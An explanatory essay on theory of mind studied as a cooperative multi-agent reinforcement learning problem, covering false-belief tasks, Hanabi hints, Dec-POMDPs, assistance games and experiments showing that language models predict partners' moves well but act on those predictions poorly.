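# Theory of mind as a cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning problem: repeated interaction between people and language models

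## Theory of mind, reinforcement learning and the games used to study them

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and intentions to others and use these to predict and respond to their actions. A person uses it when they see a neighbour patting his pockets at his front door and guess that he wants his keys and thinks he has them on him. Psychologists have tested apes and young children for this ability since the late 1970s. More recently, researchers have given the same tests to large language models, the programs behind AI chatbots.

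Most of these tests consist of a short story and a question about it. Vaithilingam Sudhakar (2024), in *Multi-Agent Language Models*, instead proposed treating theory of mind in language models as a cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning problem. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error from rewards, and their actions affect one another. In the cooperative case, they all receive the same reward, so they have to learn to work together. The proposal's test cases come from game theory and a card game.

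### Beliefs, and beliefs about beliefs

The term "theory of mind" comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether chimpanzees have one. By their definition, an individual has a theory of mind if it imputes mental states to itself and others. They called this a theory because mental states cannot be observed directly, but can be inferred and used to predict behaviour.

Premack and Woodruff showed Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, short videotapes of a person in a cage struggling to reach bananas that, for instance, hung overhead or lay outside the bars. They froze the last five seconds of each tape and offered her two photographs, one of which showed a solution, such as the person stepping onto a box. Sarah picked the solution on 21 of 24 trials, and all her errors were on one problem, in which the person first had to lift heavy cement blocks off a box. Premack and Woodruff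 suggested that she thought the person wanted the bananas and knew how to get them. They also granted that the experiment could not settle this, because Sarah might have been completing a familiar sequence of actions or choosing what she would have done in the person's place.

A similar ambiguity affects any test in which the person observed has true beliefs, because an observer can then predict much of that person's behaviour from the facts alone. Developmental psychologists therefore turned to false beliefs. In a classic story introduced by Wimmer and Perner in 1983, a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to a drawer. The experimenter then asks a child where Maxi will look for the chocolate when he comes back. A child who answers "in the cupboard" has distinguished where Maxi believes the chocolate is from where it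 actually is.

*Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (Wellman, Cross and Watson, 2001) pooled 178 studies of such tasks. Three-year-olds typically do worse than chance because they say that Maxi will look in the drawer, where the chocolate really is. Children come to do better than chance over the preschool years, and this pattern held across countries and many variations of the task. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, researchers still dispute whether infants understand false beliefs and doubt that apes do, although apes do grasp what others want and know.

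A second-order belief is a belief about someone else's belief. Arslan, Taatgen and Verbrugge (2017), in *Five-Year-Olds' Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks*, used a story about a brother and sister. Murat puts his chocolate in a drawer and leaves the room. Ayla moves it to the toy box. Murat sees her do it through the window, but Ayla does not notice him. The child must then say where Ayla thinks Murat will look. The correct answer is the drawer, because Ayla does not know that Murat saw her. Children start to pass such tasks one to three years after they start to pass first-order false belief tasks.

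In the version that Arslan and colleagues gave to 72 five- and six-year-olds, the mother later moves the chocolate again, to the TV stand, while both children are out. This extra move separates two kinds of wrong answer. A child who says "TV stand" is reporting where the chocolate is, while one who says "toy box" is reporting where Murat believes it is and leaving out what Ayla thinks he believes. Only 17% of the answers were correct, and 65% of the wrong ones were "toy box", one level short of the reasoning required. Beliefs can be nested further in principle, though Premack and Woodruff thought that about four levels were enough to make people uncomfortable.

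### Language models take the test

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers called weights. Its developers set the weights by training it on an enormous amount of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). The model writes by predicting a token, adding it to the text and predicting again. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and hold a conversation.

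Such models can pass false-belief tests. The review in *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which the psychologist Michal Kosinski gave OpenAI's GPT-4 forty newly written tasks, which it could not have memorised from its training text. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do. But Tomer Ullman, another psychologist, showed that small changes to such tasks could make an earlier model, GPT-3.5, fail. In one standard story, a person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and so believes it contains chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn, GPT-3.5 still answered as if the person held the false belief.

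*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) reports that more recent models match people on a range of such tests, but attributes part of the apparent success to test items leaking into the training data and to the format of the questions. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) examined the internals of one mid-sized model and found components that track whether a representation no longer matches the current state of the world. The same components respond to a photograph that no longer matches the scene, a case that involves no beliefs. The model may also have components specific to beliefs, but a correct answer about Maxi is weak evidence for them.

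### Agents, rewards and policies

In reinforcement learning, an agent is whatever makes the decisions, and the environment is everything it deals with, including any other agents. At each step the agent takes an action, the environment changes, and the agent receives a reward, which is a number. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action, or the probability of each action, from what it has seen so far. An episode is one complete run, such as a single game of cards.

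The agent's task is to find a policy that earns as much reward as possible over the whole episode, so a costly move now can be worth making if it pays off later. Researchers often count later rewards for somewhat less than immediate ones. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the total to maximise is

$r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$

where $r_1$ is the reward at the first step, $r_2$ the reward at the second, and so on.

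An agent often sees only part of what matters. A poker player does not see the other hands, and a negotiator does not know the other side's limit. Under such partial observation, a sensible policy has to use the history of what the agent has seen and done, because it contains clues about the rest. When the hidden part includes what another agent knows or intends, inferring it from these clues begins to resemble theory of mind.

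A language model fits this scheme fairly naturally. Its input text is its observation, the text it writes is its action, and the model itself is the policy. Its behaviour can change in two ways. A developer can adjust the weights, for example to make rewarded actions more likely, and the change then persists in every later conversation. The weights can also stay fixed while the input text changes. Van Duijn and colleagues give the example of a prompt that lists a few English words with their French translations and ends with "cheese". The model continues with "fromage" without being retrained.

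In-context adaptation to a partner is a change in a model's behaviour that occurs because the record of their interaction is in its input. For example, if a model plays ten games with someone who always discards the oldest card, and those games are in its input, it may come to expect the habit. If the record is deleted, the model loses that expectation unless someone has stored the information elsewhere or trained it into the weights. A claim that a model "learned" to work with a partner can refer to either in-context adaptation or training of the weights, and the two require different evidence.

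### Shared interests, mixed motives and conflict

Games differ in how the players' rewards are related. In a fully cooperative game, every player receives the same reward. In a zero-sum game, such as chess, one player's gain is the other's loss. In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict, as they do in most dealings between people.

*The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) explains why cooperative games are not easier than competitive ones. In a two-player zero-sum game, an agent can look for an equilibrium, a set of policies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Its part of any such equilibrium guarantees it a minimum result against every possible opponent, so it can play well without knowing who the opponent is. A cooperative game offers no comparable guarantee, because the worth of one player's policy depends on what the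 teammates do. In some equilibria, nobody gives useful signals and nobody heeds them. No player can improve on this alone, since a signal is useless if the others ignore it.

### Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players. Bard and colleagues proposed it as a test for AI because it seems to demand reasoning about what others believe and intend. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The players try to build one shared stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5. Each player has four or five cards, depending on the number of players, and holds them facing outward, so players can see every hand except their own.

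On each turn a player does one of three things:

- **Give a hint.** The player names a colour or a rank and points out all the cards in one teammate's hand that match it. This costs one of the team's 8 hint tokens.
- **Discard a card.** The team recovers a token, and the player draws a replacement.
- **Play a card.** If it is the next card its stack needs, it goes on the stack. If not, it goes to the discard pile and the team loses one of its 3 lives.

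Completing a stack also recovers a token. The game ends when all five stacks are complete, when the team loses its third life, or when someone has drawn the last card and every player has had one more turn. The team scores a point for each card on the stacks, up to 25, but scores 0 if it loses all its lives.

Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to identify both the colour and the rank of every card it needs to play. Good players therefore have to get more out of a hint than its literal content. In one of the paper's examples (with names added), the yellow stack has reached 2 and the red stack is empty. Ben holds a red 1, which the team can play at once, and a yellow 1, which it no longer needs. Ann tells Ben which of his cards is red.

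Taken literally, the hint means only that Ben's card is red, so it could be any number from 1 to 5. But he can ask why Ann used a token on it. She can see the card, and she could instead have told Cara, the next player, about a playable blue 1. She would have had little reason to mention Ben's card if it were of no immediate use, so it is probably playable. Since the red stack is empty, that would make it the red 1. Ben may also notice that Ann said "red" when she could have said "1", perhaps because "1" would have pointed to another card that he should not play.

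Ben's inference could be wrong, because players also use hints to protect a valuable card from being discarded. If that was Ann's purpose, the team loses a life when Ben acts on his inference. The hint works only if Ann expects Ben to reason this way and Ben assumes that she does.

Experienced players go further with a move called the finesse. In the same position, the white stack stands at 1 and Cara holds a red 2. Ann tells Cara that this card is a 2. Cara will probably take it for the white 2, which the team needs, and try to play it. Ben, who plays before Cara, can see that she is mistaken. Since Ann would be unlikely to cause a mistake on purpose, Ben infers that he holds the red 1 himself, most likely as his newest card, and that Ann is counting on him to play it. He does, and Cara can then play her red 2, so the team has played two cards for one hint token. Like the child in the Maxi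 story, Ben predicts what someone with a false belief will do, but he also has to act on his prediction.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The best-known mixed-motive game is the prisoner's dilemma. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the police hold two bank robbers in separate cells. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the first goes free and the second serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison with the promise of early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor can only secure token sentences. Staying silent counts as cooperating with the other prisoner, and confessing counts as defecting.

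Game theorists replace the sentences with points. A common choice is 5, 3, 1 and 0, with the row player's points first in each cell:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns a player 5 points instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Defecting is therefore always the better move, but two players who both defect get 1 point each when they could have had 3. The game is not zero-sum, since the players' combined score is 6 if both cooperate, 5 if only one does and 2 if neither does. Taking turns exploiting each other would earn each player an average of 2.5 points a round, which is less than the 3 they would get from steady cooperation.

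In a single round, defection earns more points whatever the other player does, so a player who cares only about points gains nothing from using theory of mind to predict the other's choice. When the same two players meet repeatedly, each can reward or punish what the other did before, so it helps to know whether this particular partner retaliates, forgives or takes advantage.

### Social reasoning as learning to work with others

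*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) describes the usual tests of language models as "largely predictive and spectatorial", because the model comments on a scene in which it has no part. In a game, the model takes part, and its score depends on how it uses its understanding of a partner, which is a different skill from describing that partner correctly. This difference may matter, since *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) reports a significant gap between models' results on story tests and their performance in live interaction. Vaithilingam Sudhakar goes beyond testing and proposes that artificial agents can learn to collaborate through repeated interaction "in the same principled manner as humans would", a claim that *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (Vaithilingam Sudhakar, Nekoei and colleagues, 2025) repeats almost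 word for word. The proposal raises the questions of whether social reasoning can be studied as success in working with others and whether it can be taught by rewarding that success. A high score might come from a private code that two agents developed by training together, without any grasp of what anyone believes. People also may not learn to cooperate in the way the proposal supposes, since Bard and colleagues observe that beginners at Hanabi give and understand hints like Ann's in their first game, before they have any repetition to learn from.

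## How the framing turns social reasoning into a learning problem

This framing comes from a proposal that Vaithilingam Sudhakar wrote as a doctoral student at Polytechnique Montréal, dated April 2024 and put online in June 2025. It describes two finished studies and a plan for further work with three goals. The first is to benchmark the theory of mind of current language models by having them play Hanabi with each other and with agents that learned the game through reinforcement learning. The second is to transfer what an agent has learned between games with different numbers of players, since training from scratch for three, four or five players takes billions of interactions. The third is to adapt to unfamiliar partners after only a few games. The first and third goals bear directly on theory of mind, while the second is mainly about saving computation.

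The plan relies on language for two reasons. People find it easier to coordinate with a policy that someone can summarise in words, and in most real situations they can talk to or negotiate with their partners. To support the comparison with human learning, Vaithilingam Sudhakar and colleagues add that people learn to understand their partners and reason from their perspective through repeated interactions. But neither their paper nor the proposal backs the comparison with a study of how people learn.

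The general idea is older than the proposal. In *Interactive AI with a Theory of Mind*, Çelikok, Peltola and colleagues (2019) argued that researchers should treat human–AI interaction as a multi-agent problem in which each side needs a model of the other. They objected that existing systems treat users as sources of data and are built on the assumption that users treat the system as a tool.

### One turn of Hanabi in symbols

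The formal model behind the proposal is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Several agents share one reward, see different parts of the situation and act separately. Vaithilingam Sudhakar and colleagues write it as a list of eight parts:

$G = \langle S, A, P, R, \Omega, O, N, \gamma \rangle$

The table shows what each part corresponds to in the turn when Ann tells Ben which of his cards is red, and when a person and a language model work on a document together.

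| Part | Meaning | Ann's hint to Ben | Editing a document |
|---|---|---|---|
| $S$ | Possible states of the whole situation | All hands, the deck, the stacks, tokens and lives | The text, and what the person knows and wants |
| $A$ | Available actions | Hint, play or discard | Edits, suggestions, questions, acceptances, rejections |
| $P$ | Probability of each next state, given everyone's actions | The team has one hint token fewer, and Ben is next | The text changes, and perhaps the person's plans do too |
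| $R$ | Shared reward | Nothing yet; a point if Ben then plays the red 1 | Unclear |
| $\Omega$ | Possible observations | For Ben: the hint, the table and two hands | The text and the messages |
| $O$ | Rule for who observes what | Ben sees every hand except his own | The model does not see the person's unspoken intentions |
| $N$ | Number of agents | 3 | 2 |
| $\gamma$ | Discount factor | Weight on later points | Weight on the final draft compared with quick help now |

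The policy of agent $i$ is $\pi^i(a^i \mid \tau^i)$, where $a^i$ is an action and $\tau^i$ is the history of what that agent has observed and done. The team wants the combination of policies with the highest expected total reward:

$\max_{\pi^1, \dots, \pi^N} \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right]$

Here $s_t$ is the state at step $t$ and $a_t$ contains the actions of all the agents. Hanabi players take turns, so at each step all but one do nothing.

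Finding the best combination of policies is very hard. Suppose two agents each act three times, and each time they see one of two things and choose one of two actions. Each agent has 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 possible observation histories and must fix an action for each, so it has $2^{14}$, or 16,384, possible policies, and the pair has about 268 million combinations. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) proves that with two or more agents, no algorithm can solve all such problems in time polynomial in their size. Researchers who train Hanabi agents therefore look for good policies without expecting to find the best.

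Bernstein and colleagues describe their subject as "centralized planning for distributed agents". A single planner works out all the agents' policies beforehand, and the agents then carry them out separately. This suits programs that play Hanabi with each other, because the developer can choose every player's policy. When one of the players is a person, the developer can choose only the other players' policies.

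### From the card table to a document

Unlike Hanabi, co-writing has no built-in scoring rule. *MindCopilot* (Fang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes co-writing as a decision process with document states, the assistant's suggestions, the person's responses and a rule for how the document changes, but no reward function. It judges the assistant by how often people would accept a suggestion and how much work it takes to repair afterwards, because a person may accept a sentence and then spend a long time fixing it.

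Anyone who wants to train the assistant has to supply a reward. Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, used

$R = R_{\text{task}} - 0.01 \, C_{\text{effort}}$

where $R_{\text{task}}$ is a score for the finished work and $C_{\text{effort}}$ combines the number of turns the user takes with the length of the messages on both sides. A second language model played the user, with access to requirements that the assistant could not see. The assistant learned to draft a reply, predict the user's response to it and revise the draft before showing it. On mathematics problems its accuracy was 79.6%, against 74.1% for an assistant that learned from reward alone. Adding the training in prediction also reduced the number of user replies by 17% on writing tasks. So anticipating a partner can pay off, at least when the partner is another program. *CollabLLM* (2025) also uses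 a simulated user for document editing, and has a language model judge how engaging the assistant is.

In both cases the researchers chose the reward, and a real writer may not share it. She may want to keep her own voice or to learn by struggling with a paragraph, and the formula above includes neither goal. A more general model, the partially observable stochastic game, can represent these differences because it gives each agent $i$ its own reward function $R^i$. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) use it in *Position* to analyse theory of mind in language models. A Dec-POMDP is the special case in which all the reward functions are the same. Vaithilingam Sudhakar's own definition of multi-agent reinforcement learning also allows a separate reward for each agent, so a shared reward for the person and the model is an additional assumption.

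It is also unclear what counts as one action. A Hanabi player with five cards and one teammate has at most 20 moves: five cards to play, five to discard, and hints about five colours and five ranks. A language model's action could be a token, a message or a complete revision. Zeng and colleagues give their assistant three moves (ask a question, show a draft, submit the last draft) and let it choose the words. They do not penalise it for drafts the user never sees. In the model of Fang and colleagues, the assistant can only make suggestions, and the person makes every change to the document.

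A Dec-POMDP can model work on a shared document. *Assembling the CREW* (2026) describes several AI agents that write the related-work section of a scientific paper together. Each agent picks a passage to edit and states how confident it is. If two agents pick the same passage, the more confident one edits it. The system then divides the credit for a common reward among the agents. The Dec-POMDP fits this case well because the designers built every agent and chose their common goal.

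### When only the person knows the goal

In an assistance game, a person and an AI share a single reward function, but only the person knows what it is. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) writes the function as $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, where $a^H$ and $a^R$ are the actions of the human and the robot and $\theta$ stands for what the human wants. The game is a special case of the Dec-POMDP, and it is easier to solve than the general case because $\theta$ is the only private information.

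"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" gives an example in which a person and a robot make office supplies. The reward is $\theta$ for each paperclip and $1 - \theta$ for each staple. The person goes first and makes two items. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.52, so the person very slightly prefers paperclips. Acting alone, she would make two paperclips and earn 1.04. But anyone with a $\theta$ above 0.5 would do the same, so a robot that initially considered all values from 0 to 1 equally likely would now have an average estimate of 0.75 and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, she earns only 1.00 herself, but the robot concludes that she values them about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.04 points to gain 3.2. To see that this is worthwhile, she has to predict what the robot will infer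 from her action, so in this game the person needs a theory of the robot's "mind" as well.

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) presents assistance games as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of training AI assistants to give responses that human raters prefer. The paper argues that raters can be fooled, and that a model rewarded for one reply at a time has little reason to ask what the user wants. It tests assistance games in a version of the building game Minecraft where the human player can see a plan of the house to build and the assistant cannot. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible houses. A standard learning algorithm produced an assistant that built essentially none of the house. The paper's method trains a network to predict both the reward and the human's actions, then uses those predictions to plan. That assistant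 built 27% of the house and reduced a simulated human player's building actions from 200 to 158. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with its help.

An AI can therefore learn to infer a goal that nobody states. But the Minecraft player had a definite house to copy, and the standard model treats $\theta$ as fixed. Writers, by contrast, often find out what they want by looking at a draft. A document may also have several authors who want different things. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) points out that people who share an assistant may then gain by misleading it about their preferences.

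Even with one honest user, the assistant needs a model of how she behaves to interpret her choices. Her accepting a suggestion reveals a lot about what she wants if she is fussy, but little if she accepts nearly every suggestion to be done with it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) states formally that what the robot should conclude from an action depends on the human's whole policy, because the policy determines how likely that action was under each possible goal.

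### Where theory of mind enters

The same holds for choosing an action. Riemer and colleagues define the best policy for agent $i$ over $T$ steps as

$\pi^{i*} = \arg\max_{\pi^i} \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r^i_t \,\middle|\, s_1, \pi^{-i}\right]$

where $s_1$ is the starting state and $\pi^{-i}$ stands for the policies of all the other agents. Since the best policy depends on $\pi^{-i}$, an agent that does not know its partner's policy has to infer it from the history of their interaction. Suppose the partner is one of several types, and type $k$ follows the policy $\pi_k$. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each type after a series of actions is

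$P(k \mid \text{history}) \propto P(k) \prod_t \pi_k(a_t \mid h_t)$

where $a_t$ is what the partner did at step $t$ and $h_t$ is what the partner had seen by then. In words, a type becomes more probable if it would have been likely to act as the partner did.

In an example with invented numbers, Ben thinks Ann is equally likely to be one of two types of player. With the first type, 90% of hints point to a playable card. The second type prefers to protect valuable cards, and only 30% of its hints point to a playable one. So when Ann tells Ben which card is red, the chance that he can play it is 60%. If a successful play is worth 1 point and losing a life is as bad as losing 2 points, playing the card makes sense only when the chance is above two in three, so Ben should wait.

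Now suppose Ben has already watched Ann give Cara three hints, all about playable cards, which he can check because he sees Cara's hand. The probability that Ann mostly hints at playable cards rises to 96%, the chance that his red card is playable rises to 88%, and he should play it. His cards, the hint and the reward are the same as before, and only his view of Ann has changed.

Ann's beliefs and intentions matter to Ben's calculation only insofar as they help him predict her behaviour, which is a narrower notion of theory of mind than the one psychologists use. The calculation also depends on Ben not knowing what sort of player Ann is. If a developer had trained the two together until their habits were fixed, Ben would still have to work out his cards from her hints. But he would have no reason to consider other ways she might play, so a shared reward alone does not teach an agent to work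 out how an unfamiliar partner plays.

### Three ways to represent a partner

The most direct design gives the agent a component that predicts what the partner will do. Vaithilingam Sudhakar plans a language model with a separate output for each partner, trained to predict that partner's actions. A few recorded games would be enough to adjust the model to a new partner. Researchers can test these predictions against what the partner does. But if the component learns only that a partner usually plays her newest card, and not why, it may fail when the situation changes.

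A richer design includes the partner's own beliefs. In the interactive POMDP of Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2011), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, an agent keeps track of the physical situation and of possible models of the other agent, which may contain models of the first agent in turn. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) gives the states that an agent $i$ at level $l$ considers as

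$IS_{i,l} = S \times M_{j,l-1}$

where $M_{j,l-1}$ is the set of models of agent $j$ one level down. At level 0, the agent considers only the physical states $S$ and treats the other agent as random noise.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi illustrate this with two agents facing two doors, one hiding a prize and the other a tiger. Opening the prize door earns 10 points, and opening the tiger's door loses 100. Listening loses 1 point and indicates the tiger's side correctly 85% of the time. If only the next move counts, opening a door is better than listening once an agent is more than 90% sure where the tiger is. One growl is not enough, but two from the same side raise its confidence to 97%. If the other agent opens a door between the two growls, however, the tiger is placed at random again, and the first growl no longer indicates where it is. A creak suggests that the other agent has opened a door,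 but it is not a reliable signal. The agent can do better by also modeling what the other agent believes, since the other has been hearing growls too and may now be confident enough to open a door.

An interactive POMDP describes the problem from a single agent's point of view and needs neither a shared reward nor a central planner. In these respects it fits a person and a language model better than a Dec-POMDP does. However, it requires a lot of computation. With $M$ models at each level, an agent at level $l$ has to solve on the order of $M^l$ planning problems, or about a thousand for ten models and three levels.

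One level of nesting may be enough to help. Çelikok and colleagues had ten people play a version of Twenty Questions in which an AI tried to guess a secret word by asking whether other words were relevant to it. One version of the AI assumed that people simply reported relevance, while the other assumed that they had a model of the AI and chose answers to steer it. Participants did better with the second version, and the difference was statistically significant after 12 questions. The study was small, and participants were told to help the AI, which makes strategic answers more likely than in ordinary use.

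Researchers can also leave out a partner model and see whether one forms. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, trained agents to make soup with a partner in the cooperative video game Overcooked. The agents were recurrent networks, which carry memory from one step to the next. Partners differed in how quickly they prepared ingredients and served soup, and the agents could not see these speeds directly. The agents received a reward only for finished soup.

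The agents learned to give partners the task they were faster at, including partners with combinations of speeds that had not come up in training. Mon-Williams and colleagues then tried to read the partner's speeds from the agent's memory with a simple statistical test. The test did no better than chance at the start of an episode but became more accurate as the two worked together. It was much less accurate for agents that could not choose the partner's task and so had little use for the information. This suggests that a partner model can arise from reward alone if partners vary and knowing about them changes what the agent should do. However, the model covered only two speeds and no beliefs, and the partners always accepted the task they were given.

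### Two meanings of "repeated interaction"

The Overcooked agents learned from two kinds of repetition. During training, the algorithm adjusted their weights to earn more reward across a long series of partners, which taught them how to learn about partners in general. Within an episode, an agent played with one partner for several hundred steps. Its weights stayed the same, but its memory changed as it gained information about that partner.

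The phrase "repeated interactions" in the proposal covers both the billions of training games that Vaithilingam Sudhakar mentions and the handful of games with one player in which an agent should adapt to a new partner. The language models that people use are mostly in the second situation. Riemer and colleagues note that continuing to train a large model for each user costs too much, so the model has to adapt in context. In simulations by Fang and colleagues, giving a writing assistant the history of earlier suggestions and responses raised one model's acceptance rate from 7.0% to 10.4%.

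The comparison with people depends on which meaning is intended. Someone playing a first game with Ann has already spent years dealing with other people. Training with many different partners might play a similar role for an AI, and a few games with Ann would then correspond to getting to know her. Training against copies of itself gives an agent a lot of practice but little variety, and has no obvious human equivalent.

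The formal model leaves out the second kind of repetition, from one game to the next, unless a designer adds it. In the Dec-POMDP that Vaithilingam Sudhakar and colleagues use, an agent's history begins with the first observation of the current episode, which in Hanabi is normally a single game. If Ben noticed last week that Ann likes to protect her 5s, his history in today's game doesn't include that. The designer can treat a series of games with the same partner as one episode, or store a summary of earlier games and add it to what the agent sees when the next game begins.

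## Predicting a partner and responding well are different skills

A record of earlier games helps an agent only if the agent acts on it. Riemer and colleagues therefore distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt to them by choosing actions that suit their actual behaviour. Psychologists seldom need this distinction, because they can usually assume that people act on what they expect of others. Riemer and colleagues argue that this assumption is unsafe for a language model, whose answers to two questions about the same situation may not come from the same reasoning.

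### Two ways to keep score

Literal loss compares what the partner did over $T$ steps with what the agent predicted:

$L_{\text{literal}} = D\left(\phi(a^{-i}_1, \dots, a^{-i}_T),\ \phi(\hat{a}^{-i}_1, \dots, \hat{a}^{-i}_T)\right)$

Here $a^{-i}_t$ is the partner's action, $\hat{a}^{-i}_t$ is the prediction and $D$ is any measure of distance. The function $\phi$ picks out the aspect of behaviour that matters for the test. In the experiments of Riemer and colleagues, $\phi$ leaves the actions unchanged and $D$ is the percentage of wrong predictions. But $\phi$ could translate actions into the beliefs or intentions behind them, so the definition also covers the question about Maxi's chocolate.

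Functional theory of mind is a matter of regret, the reward that the agent missed:

$\Delta_{\text{functional}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(r^{i*}_t - r^i_t\right)$

where $r^i_t$ is the agent's reward and $r^{i*}_t$ is what the best response to this partner would have earned. Summed over successive games with the same new partner, this quantity becomes adaptation regret. The best response takes the partner's policy as known from the start. A newcomer has to discover it, so even a very good player will have some regret.

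In Hanabi, Ben's literal theory of mind would be his belief about his own cards, and his functional theory of mind would depend on the points his team failed to score. Nobody knows the best possible score with a given set of partners, so researchers use the actual score instead. This works for comparing two agents who play with the same partner, but if the partners differ, a low score may be the partner's fault.

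Later work does not always separate the two terms clearly. *DialToM* (2026), a test based on conversations, adopts the distinction but describes the functional side as "active forecasting". By the definitions above, a forecast is literal until the model uses it to choose its own action.

### A partner who always plays rock

Suppose a partner plays rock 100 times in a row, and a win is worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The best response is to play paper every time, for 100 points. Someone who picks moves at random wins, ties and loses about equally often and scores about 0, so their regret, or shortfall from the best response, is about 1.0 per round. A player who picks the first move at random and then realises that the partner never changes would have an average regret of 1 point in that round and none afterwards, or 0.01 per round.

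Riemer and colleagues ran this game with several language models. The partner played the same move every round, and they chose that move at random from rock, paper and scissors so that a model could not do well just by favouring paper. To measure prediction, they gave the model the record of past rounds and had it complete a sentence about what the partner chose next. They used a separate prompt to get the model's own move.

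| Player | Partner's moves predicted | Regret per round if it had acted on its predictions | Actual regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular learner | 97.4% | 0.039 | 0.083 |
| Llama-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.048 | 0.971 |
| Llama-2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.119 | 0.857 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.050 | 0.542 |

Llama-2 70B, which Meta released in 2023, predicted almost every move but still did about as badly as a random player. The third column shows how many points it lost. A player who acts on a wrong prediction loses 1 or 2 points, 1.5 on average, so one who is wrong 3.2% of the time and otherwise plays sensibly should lose only 0.048 points per round.

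The tabular learner in the first row is a simple program that keeps a table of how well each move has scored after each combination of previous moves. It tries untested moves early because its initial estimates for them are high. A second table counts the partner's moves. The program is not given the rules, and its regret of 8 points in 100 rounds comes mostly from experimenting.

The chat version of Llama-2, which Meta trained further to hold conversations, predicted a little worse than the original and played a little better. Riemer and colleagues find this unsurprising, since a language model originally learns to continue sequences, not to choose good moves. The same fact makes the 96.8% less impressive, because after thirty lines that all end in the same word, that word is the obvious continuation, whether or not the model represents a player.

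### Supplying the partner's next move

Perhaps the models chose badly because nothing prompted them to make a prediction first. Riemer and colleagues put Mixtral's own prediction into the prompt before it chose its move, which reduced its loss from 0.881 to 0.643 per round with the same question-and-answer format. (The 0.542 in the table comes from a different format, in which they took the move straight from the model's probabilities for the next word.) Even with the prediction in the prompt, Mixtral lost far more than the 0.119 per round it would have lost by acting on its predictions, which were right 92.0% of the time.

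They then told a newer model, Llama-3 70B Instruct, what the partner was actually about to play. For this they used three games: rock, paper, scissors; a prisoner's dilemma; and the battle of the sexes. The last is about a couple who want to spend the evening together but prefer different events. With the model's points first, the payoffs are:

| | Partner picks A | Partner picks B |
|---|---|---|
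| **Model picks A** | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |
| **Model picks B** | 0, 0 | 7, 10 |

If the partner always insists on B, the model should give in and take 7 points, because holding out for A earns nothing.

Even when given the partner's next move, Llama-3 lost 0.238 points per round in rock, paper, scissors, 1.343 in the battle of the sexes and 0.839 in the prisoner's dilemma. The tabular learner, which learned only by trial and error, lost 0.083, 0.211 and 0.086 in the same games. Reminding Llama-3 to maximise points lowered its losses to 0.153, 0.785 and 0.767, still well above the tabular learner's.

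Riemer and colleagues found some clues to the cause by deleting parts of the prompt. They had replaced "rock", "paper" and "scissors" with arbitrary letters, so the model had to work out from the rules which move beat which. When they removed the record of past rounds but kept the rules and the partner's next move, the loss rose from 0.153 to 1.275, which is worse than random play. The model had apparently relied on seeing which of its moves had won before. In the prisoner's dilemma, removing the record instead cut the loss from 0.767 to 0.206. They conclude that reasoning over a long input is central to the difficulty.

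Regret in the prisoner's dilemma doesn't necessarily mean that a model mispredicted its partner. In this version of the game, mutual cooperation earns each player 8 points and mutual defection 5, while a lone defector gets 10 and the other player 0. A model that learns that its partner will cooperate, and cooperates in return, therefore has a regret of 2, though it may have understood the partner and chosen not to exploit them. The game also doesn't require any adaptation to a partner who repeats one move, because defecting is best whichever move it is. Rock, paper, scissors is a better test of adaptation, because a model that uses the best response to one such partner against another, picked at random, scores on average 1.0 point per round less than it could have.

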